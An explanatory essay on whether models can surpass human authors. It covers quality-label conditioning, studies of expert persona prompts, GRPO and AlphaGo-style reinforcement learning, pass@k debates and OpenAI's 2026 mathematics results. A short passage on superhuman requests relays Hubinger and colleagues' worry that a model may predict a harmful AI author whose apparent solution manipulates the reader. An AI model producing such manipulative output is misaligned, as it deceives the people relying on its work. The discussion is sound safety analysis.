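How good a model's output can be when it is prompted with a quality label depends on what the label describes. In the earlier example of a thousand physicists, the average paper scored 50, the best physicist averaged 75 and the best single paper scored 98. Suppose the top tenth of papers average 85. A perfect imitator asked for a top-tenth paper would also average 85, which is above the best physicist's average but below the best paper's score. If the labels rated physicists instead of papers, asking for the best physicist would give an average of 75. Voting or pooling might raise these averages.

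Labelling errors lower the imitator's score. If half the papers labelled as top-tenth were actually average, the imitator would score 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5, again below the best physicist.

The experiments on text don't show which of these standards the models met, because Korbak, Gao, Cui and their colleagues compared labelled models with ordinary ones, not with the people who wrote the training data. Their results show that labels improve a model's output, but not that the output is better than the work of the best authors or even the best tenth of documents.

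For research papers, an obvious label is the number of citations. Nobody seems to have published a text model that takes citation counts as a label in its prompt. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) comes closest, but it uses citation labels to train a reward model. Conditioning on citations directly would be simple. Developers would label each paper by how often it was cited compared with papers of the same field and age, and then ask the model for a paper with the top label. Besides the problem of luck, the model would copy any feature that tends to accompany citations. If survey articles are cited more than new experiments, a request for a highly cited paper would often produce a survey.

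## Telling a model to answer as an expert

Most chatbot users have no quality label to enter, but they can describe the author they want with a persona prompt, such as "You are an expert in physics." If a model has learned to imitate many authors, describing a better one should produce better answers.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on how chatbots take on characters, argues that a reply to a question on the internet is more likely to be correct if the text has already described the person replying as smart and honest. A model trained to predict internet text well should therefore answer better after such a description.

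In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, naming a group that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They point out that this shows only that the model predicted a report claiming a solution, which may not be its best attempt at one.

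Users adopted the idea quickly, and by June 2023 a popular guide on Reddit recommended starting prompts with "Act as a" and a role. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Some early ones reported better reasoning, including one that had a model play a coin to answer questions about coin flips. But 15 of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models, and some didn't include a comparison without a persona.

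### Questions with a right answer

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then ran their own test of nine chat models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some personas, such as "an expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. Another model wrote other personas to fit each question at three levels of specialization, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization.

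Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The best case was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which improved on 37 percent of tasks and got significantly worse on none when given personas at the middle level of specialization. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, given the most specialized personas, got worse on 22 percent of tasks and improved on half as many. Across the models, expert personas helped or did no harm in history, but lowered accuracy or failed to help in physics and engineering.

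Irrelevant details, such as telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favorite color was green, could lower accuracy much more. For each task, the researchers compared the worst result from 12 names or six colors with the result without a persona. In some cases, accuracy was almost 30 percentage points lower. Picking the worst of several results exaggerates the typical effect, but names and colors also lowered accuracy on average.

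Larger models were no more robust. The researchers tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant details, and having them answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one, but these remedies helped only the largest models. If a model used the prompt only to infer how skilled its author was, a favorite color in the persona should hardly matter. Part of a persona's effect may therefore come from the extra text disturbing the model.

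*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas made models worse at recalling facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. The larger drop with the long persona may partly explain why these results look worse than those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who usually used single-sentence personas.

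Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which another language model grades open-ended answers out of 10. Long expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40 points), extracting information (0.65) and science and engineering (0.60). Scores fell in coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). On one mathematics question, a small model had to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one falls short. With a mathematics expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that fall short.

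*Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, cite it among several evaluations that found small and unpredictable effects on accuracy.

### Sounding like an expert

Open-ended answers are harder to grade, and a judge may mistake an expert tone for expert knowledge. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. In one condition, a second model chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles for each question. A third model graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

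| Quality | No persona | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive matters | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Overall | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The overall scores are nearly equal because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity roughly cancel out. The same answers would have put the persona ahead if the judge had not graded clarity, and behind if it had not graded depth. Answers with the persona scored 0.03 points higher on requests for advice and 0.12 points lower on requests for an explanation.

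Personas also made the answers longer and added caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues warn that judge models may give higher scores to long, structured answers and professional vocabulary. Such a judge would rate a persona's answers as more knowledgeable even when only the wording had changed. Hu and colleagues think something like this happened in their science and engineering category. They write that the persona added no new facts but made the model use a structured format closer to what the judge expected.

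The study by Ji and colleagues is better evidence that personas can change an answer's content. They took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered both versions in conversations of three to five turns. The main judge, also a model, gave seven of the eight higher scores for expert depth with the role, by 1 to 20 percentage points of the scale. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length and when they used judge models from three other companies. On a sample of the answers, the main judge's depth scores agreed closely with those of three people.

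In one example, a user asked for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. With the words "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, the model proposed a way to handle the small number of sepsis cases in the data. It also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer's depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The model presumably knew these things already, and the role made it more likely to mention them.

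The deeper answers were not clearly more correct. Personas raised or lowered the score for correct statements about the subject depending on which company's model did the judging. Personas also made every model worse at following precise instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences. The share of requests in which a model followed all of these instructions fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked whether they were followed, so a judge's preferences can't explain the drop.

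Answers with a persona also tended to contain more specific claims without support. This increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so it probably occurred because personas lead models to elaborate more. The researchers also examined 321 of the unsupported claims from one model by hand. About a third were statistics, and a quarter were names of institutions or other entities. They didn't check whether the claims were false.

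### Why chat models gain so little

A model trained only by imitation has to infer what kind of author wrote the text it is continuing. Developers then train chat models further to answer as a knowledgeable, helpful assistant, so these models write like a good author by default. A persona can improve accuracy only if it makes the model write like a better author than that default.

Suppose knowledgeable authors answer 90 percent of a set of questions correctly and careless authors answer 40 percent correctly. A model that imitates the two groups equally often gets 65 percent right. If later training makes it imitate the knowledgeable group 95 percent of the time, it gets 87.5 percent right. Telling it to answer as an expert could then add at most 2.5 points.

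People who aren't experts also say "I am an expert", so the phrase is an imperfect label. If nine in ten uses came from the knowledgeable group, a model that imitated everyone who used it would get 85 percent right. That would be a big improvement for the model that has only been trained by imitation, but slightly worse than the chat model's default.

It should then be easier to make a chat model worse than better, as Karvonen found when he changed his chess model's estimate of the players' skill. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results partly fit this. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy tended to rise with the persona's education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, on 51 to 88 percent of tasks. Across all nine models, however, each step up in education added only 0.7 percentage points on average. Each step towards a narrower specialty added 0.8 points, and each step towards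 a field closer to the question added 0.2.

Personas still affect models after chat training. Hu and colleagues found that the models most heavily trained to follow standing instructions lost the most accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, but also gained the most from a persona designed to make them refuse harmful requests. On one set of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, this persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. The researchers think a persona strengthens behavior learned in chat training, such as tone, format and refusals, but interferes with recalling facts learned earlier.

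They also tested two models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Almost any persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona that matched the task helped little or no more than a random one. The extra text seems to have prompted more of the reasoning the models had learned, regardless of the expertise it described.

None of these studies compared a chat model with the same model before chat training. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether the gains are small because chat models already write like a good author by default.

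### Personas for research ideas

Some systems that generate research ideas use personas. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper, tells its language model that it is "an ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The prompts in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) include experts who apply physics, chemistry or biology to AI, with "an expert AI researcher" as the baseline. Because the baseline is also an expert persona, a comparison with it could show whether a different field helps, but not whether an expert persona is better than none.

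There is little evidence that personas improve research ideas. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports a finding that telling a model to "act as a scientist" raised its originality on psychological tests of creativity, but an original answer on such a test may not be a good research direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas only on questions with verifiable answers, and they list research ideas among the uses that still need study. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether naming a famous scientist leads a model to choose better research problems.

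Such a test would have to separate the scientist's judgment from their reputation. Much of what people write about Einstein, for example, is popular science, fiction or misattributed quotation, so a model asked to answer as Einstein might imitate the people who wrote that material instead. Even Einstein's own writing mostly records the problems he chose to write about, and much less often the ones he considered and dropped.

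In the closest quantitative test, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had GPT-4o propose consumer products for college students. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas. Ideas from a plain prompt scored 0.679. Prompts with 20 random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the score to 0.757, close to the 0.773 for ideas from human students. More eccentric personas, including Martians, did not reliably increase diversity further.

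Diversity matters when only the best idea counts. Terwiesch and colleagues note that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. Varied personas might therefore help a model match the best single work in its data without raising the average quality of its ideas. But ideas can differ in subject without differing in quality, and the researchers didn't test the quality of the persona-prompted ideas.

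Asking directly for bolder ideas backfired. When the researchers had the model make each of 100 ideas bolder, and then bolder again, diversity fell to 0.575. Many ideas ended up with similar features, particularly scents.

In another experiment, the same team tested whether better writing could explain why potential customers preferred AI-generated ideas. They had a model rewrite the human ideas in the style of the AI-generated ones, and customers' interest in buying the products hardly changed. A test of research personas could use this method by rewriting all the ideas in one style before experts rate them.

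### Asking for an author better than any human

Even if naming a good author helps, naming an impossibly good one may not, because the model may not treat the description as true. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to the essay on chatbot characters, raises this doubt about claims in prompts and gives the example "Jane has 9000 IQ". Nobody has an IQ of 9000, so a model that has learned where such sentences appear would probably continue with fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem for prompts that request extraordinary research. They suggest adding evidence that the work is real, such as its date and web address or reports about it from reliable sources.

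They also describe a stranger possibility, that the model may meet the request for expert quality by predicting text from an author who isn't human. An exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The more demanding the request, the more likely a good predictor is to attribute the text to an AI system.

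By Bayes' rule, asking a model for higher quality can sharply raise the probability that the author is an AI. Suppose the model assumes that people wrote 99.9 percent of the texts of some kind and AI systems wrote the rest. If a user asks for a quality that one in 100 human texts and one in 10 AI texts reach, the chance that the author is an AI is about 1 percent. If the user asks for a quality that one in a million human texts and one in 100 AI texts reach, the chance is about 91 percent.

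An AI author might well write something better than a human would. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model could predict the output of an AI system with harmful aims, whose apparent solution is an attempt to manipulate the reader. The model wouldn't need to be superhuman itself, because even an imperfect prediction of what such a system would write could be dangerous. The training data wouldn't need to contain text by such a system either, as long as the model assigned some probability to one existing.

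Predicting a superhuman author also doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for less than superhuman work. A developer could write increasingly demanding requests, measure the quality of the results and stop once the quality no longer improves. They think careful conditioning might raise a model's output from what a typical person would produce to the best that any conceivable person or group could. If a request calls for still better work, they expect the model to predict an AI author. Their argument assumes that the model only predicts text, and they are unsure how well this describes chat models trained on human feedback.

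## Reinforcement learning on outcomes, from Go to mathematics

Reinforcement learning on outcomes trains a model on the scores of its own attempts, so the model gets feedback on whether its answers are good. Quality labels and expert personas only change which sources it imitates. With this feedback, the averaging argument no longer applies, and the model's quality is limited by which answers it tries and how reliably they can be scored.

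### Sample, score, reinforce, repeat

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can start with a language model that has only been trained by imitation, usually called a base model, and a set of problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable. The adjusted model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

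The training examples in reinforcement learning come from the model itself and improve as it does, whereas those in imitation training are fixed. They also include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to, which DAgger could cover only with a demonstrator available. The model can also learn from its wrong answers, which it would ignore if it imitated only successes.

A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As with the robots' advantage labels, what counts is how a solution's reward compares with the expected one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network as a value function to predict the expected reward. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward, which saves the cost of the second network. Solution i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

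Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
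|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct solution, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every solution fails. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight will contain a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often sample many more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group.

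The algorithm then changes the probability of every token in every solution. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct solution that had a probability of 10 percent earns no further credit once it reaches 12 percent. This keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

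*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula in which all the tokens in a solution share one advantage. So if a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, training reinforces the mistake as well. Over many samples this should mostly correct itself, since mistaken steps lead to wrong answers more often than sound ones do.

DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on school mathematics problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on competition problems. Its accuracy also rose on two Chinese-language tests, although the reinforcement learning used only problems from the school and competition collections, which are in English.

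### Go, with and without human games

AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the best-known system that started from human play and went well past it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they first trained a network to imitate human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. On new positions, the network picked the move the human had played 57 percent of the time.

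The researchers then had the network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Every move in a won game got a reward of +1, and every move in a lost game got −1. The resulting network beat the original imitator in more than 80 percent of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. Neither network used lookahead search in these games. The team also trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

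In real matches AlphaGo searched ahead, with one network proposing moves and the value network helping to judge the resulting positions. The search worked better when the original imitation network proposed the moves than when the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suspected that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one. But the value network worked better when it had learned from the stronger network's games.

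AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game became famous because the program had estimated only about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lowering the temperature of an imitator would have made that move even rarer. The search presumably chose it because a value network trained on wins and losses rated the resulting positions highly.

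AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used no human games. It knew the rules and started with random moves. Before each move it searched ahead with the help of its network, and the search produced a probability π for every possible move. After the game, training moved the network's own probabilities p towards π, and its prediction v of the winner towards the actual result z. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss was

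(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The second term is the same cross-entropy that imitation training uses, but here the demonstrator was the program's own search, which played better than the network alone because it looked ahead. As the network caught up with the search, it also guided the search better, so the demonstrator kept improving. The first term tied the process to the results of games.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and won all of them. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

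Search during play still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. A larger version was rated 5185 on DeepMind's scale with search and 3055 when its network chose moves without search.

Go is unusually suited to learning from scratch. Even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so the outcome provides a training signal from the start. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, which keeps the win rate near one half, where results are most informative. In mathematics, a random string of symbols almost never proves a theorem, so language models first need to learn by imitation until some of their attempts succeed.

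### Language models and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, applies the cycle to problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. In 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, the company's first model of this kind. o1's performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* attributes o1's ability to both a new training process and many examples of long reasoning, so imitation probably played a part too.

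Later models continued the trend. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance kept rising as the company increased the training computation for reinforcement learning by another factor of ten. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a long "log-linear" improvement, in which each doubling of effort adds roughly the same gain.

The closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME, a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics.

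### New ability, or the same answers more often?

Gains like these could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems. They could also mean that it now usually finds solutions it used to find occasionally. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a probability of

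1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of solving it at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11 to 45 percent. But with nine or more attempts, the base model has the higher pass@k, and with 256 attempts it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

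Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several model families on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. On one programming test, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 23.8 to 28.1 percent. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 50 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 42.8 percent.

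They also compared which problems the models could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning both solved 19. The base model solved four more, and the trained model solved no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests it could have produced that reasoning itself. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

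Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the answers to hard questions, and found at least one correct line of argument for most of those questions. The programming results showed the same crossover, and programs are much harder to guess than numbers.

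DeepSeek had already noticed that GRPO improved its model's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k, and concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model was already likely to give.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tracked which correct solutions a model gains and loses during training. They found that training can make a model's existing successes more reliable but cause it to lose access to other correct solutions. In some trained models, uncertainty about individual tokens rose while the final answers became more alike, so varied wording in the reasoning is a poor sign of varied solutions.

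This loss is unsurprising given how GRPO computes its updates. Suppose a problem has two good methods and the model uses one far more often. Most groups will contain correct solutions by the common method and none by the rare one. Because the reward includes no bonus for keeping a second method, training raises the common method's probability and the rare one's share shrinks.

### How far sharpening alone can go

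If training mostly raises the probability of solutions that were already likely, better sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sharpened the probabilities of complete solutions, rather than of one token at a time as ordinary low-temperature sampling does.

The difference matters when the more probable first step leads to many endings that are each improbable. Suppose first step A has a probability of 40 percent and leads to a single ending, while first step B has a probability of 60 percent and leads to six equally likely endings, each with an overall probability of 10 percent. Squaring the probabilities of the first steps gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B is chosen 69 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions gives 0.16 for A and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for B, so A is chosen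 73 percent of the time.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities. It uses no known answers and no further training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that many of these studies use, the results on a single answer were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
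| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpening complete solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On mathematics, sharpening complete solutions recovered 87 percent of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone recovered two thirds. On programming, which the GRPO model hadn't been trained on, sharpening did better than GRPO. It also produced more varied answers over repeated attempts. However, it requires generating roughly nine times as many tokens for each answer, whereas GRPO's extra computation happens once, during training.

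For this model, then, most of what GRPO achieved was already within the base model's reach. But the model was small, its imitation training included a lot of mathematics, and the reinforcement learning run was fairly short, so the comparison may not apply to runs many times longer.

### Longer training and newly combined skills

One of the first objections to Yue and colleagues was that they had trained their models too briefly. A commenter in the online discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* pointed out that the models had only hundreds of training steps, and that o3 was far better than o1. The commenter conceded that o3 may have had a better base model, which would weaken the comparison.

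Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tried longer training in *ProRL*. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model to a recent version of the model being trained, so that the penalty for moving away from the reference wouldn't hold training back. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given. The range of problems the model could solve grew most in areas where the base model was weakest. In areas where the base model was already strong, especially mathematics, training sometimes still narrowed that range.

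Several people worked on both *ProRL* and *The Invisible Leash*, and the papers' disagreement mostly reflects which tasks and training runs are considered. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice and order of problems matter too. That fits GRPO's table, since a problem the model never solves becomes useful only after training on easier problems has raised the model's success rate on it above zero.

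Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model couldn't have seen them in its earlier training. After teaching the model each function separately, they used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model got better at these problems, and also at longer chains than any it had practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did imitating correct solutions to the two-function problems. The skill of combining steps also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic steps.

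This is some of the best evidence that outcome training can add an ability. The new ability still combined pieces the model already had, as with the facts in Abreu and colleagues' invented world.

The distinction between new ability and greater reliability also matters less as tasks get longer. If a proof takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model completes it 60 percent of the time. For a proof of 100 steps, the trained model succeeds about once in 170 attempts, while the base model would need around 10³⁰. By the strict definition the trained model has no new ability, since the base model's chance was never zero, but in practice nobody could have got that proof by sampling from the base model.

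These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and a mistake can sometimes be repaired. But they suggest why tests on short problems may understate how much training helps on long ones.

### Results no human had reached

People already knew the answers to the problems in these tests. In 2026, OpenAI's models began to settle well-known questions that mathematicians had failed to answer. By the standards of the physicists' example, these results exceed the best single work on each question, not just the best author's average.

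In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses tools that algebraic number theorists knew well, but their relevance to the problem came as a surprise.

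That looks partly like the pooling of specialists, but the model found a connection nobody had written down. It is hard to judge from the proof alone how much was new. A mathematician named Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature contained very similar ideas that the model hadn't credited.

In September, OpenAI worked on one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. In these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages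 and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The models built on human work here too. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

In late October, OpenAI announced a machine-checked construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists have used theories of this type for decades, but nobody had proved that the four-dimensional quantum version is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work as a committee of outside experts and report their findings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the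 constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on. The result settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, which concerns the theory's lowest possible energy above empty space, remains open.

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that some map between them has no kinks in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem is exactly the negation of the conjecture, and that the checker accepted the proof with no steps left open. Six accompanying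 papers conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI's announcements don't attribute these proofs to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether they repeat in mathematics what AlphaGo did in Go. The May result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI says it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics. When the company announced solutions to ten more open problems in the summer, it had released no technical details of how the models found them, according to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems* (2026).

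According to the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the search. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of training this was. GeekRadar attributes the Poincaré result to an unnamed model and doesn't describe how it was trained. The committee's statement on Yang–Mills theory doesn't discuss training either.

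OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives imitation most of the credit for modern AI. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published measurements of how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen code. Cotra and Denain (2026) use these measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. The run of new mathematics therefore came while OpenAI's imitation training was improving unusually fast.

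The same figures suggest that the later stages of training mattered a lot in earlier years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the base model. It also reports a concern that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement, because there is little test data.

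In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate the stages of training using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on a general index of ability still rose, about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov isn't sure that this result carries over to the leading companies' models. The comparison also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because other changes after base training could raise the scores.

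Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, proposes that imitation on a large corpus supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it may understate the role of reinforcement learning if training can also teach new combinations. The decisive comparison would give the base model behind one of these proofs the same number of agents, tokens and hours as the trained model had. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, and it might not be possible with a base model that can't work as an agent.

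### Dependable checks, many attempts and quick answers

Go and mathematics both make it possible to tell success from failure almost without error. The rules of Go determine the winner, and the proof checker Lean verifies whether a proof follows from its definitions and axioms. Numerical answers are a less reliable signal, because a model can reach the right one by luck or bad reasoning, but their correctness is still hard to dispute.

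The checker's reliability matters most on the hardest problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of the failures. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 correct solutions and 999 wrong ones, so about 91 percent of the solutions that training reinforces would be wrong.

Checking outcomes is of little use without many attempts to check. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, and the GRPO algorithm needs a group of answers to each problem before it can update the model. The Navier–Stokes agents could fail on almost every attempt because one success was enough and a failed attempt used only computing time.

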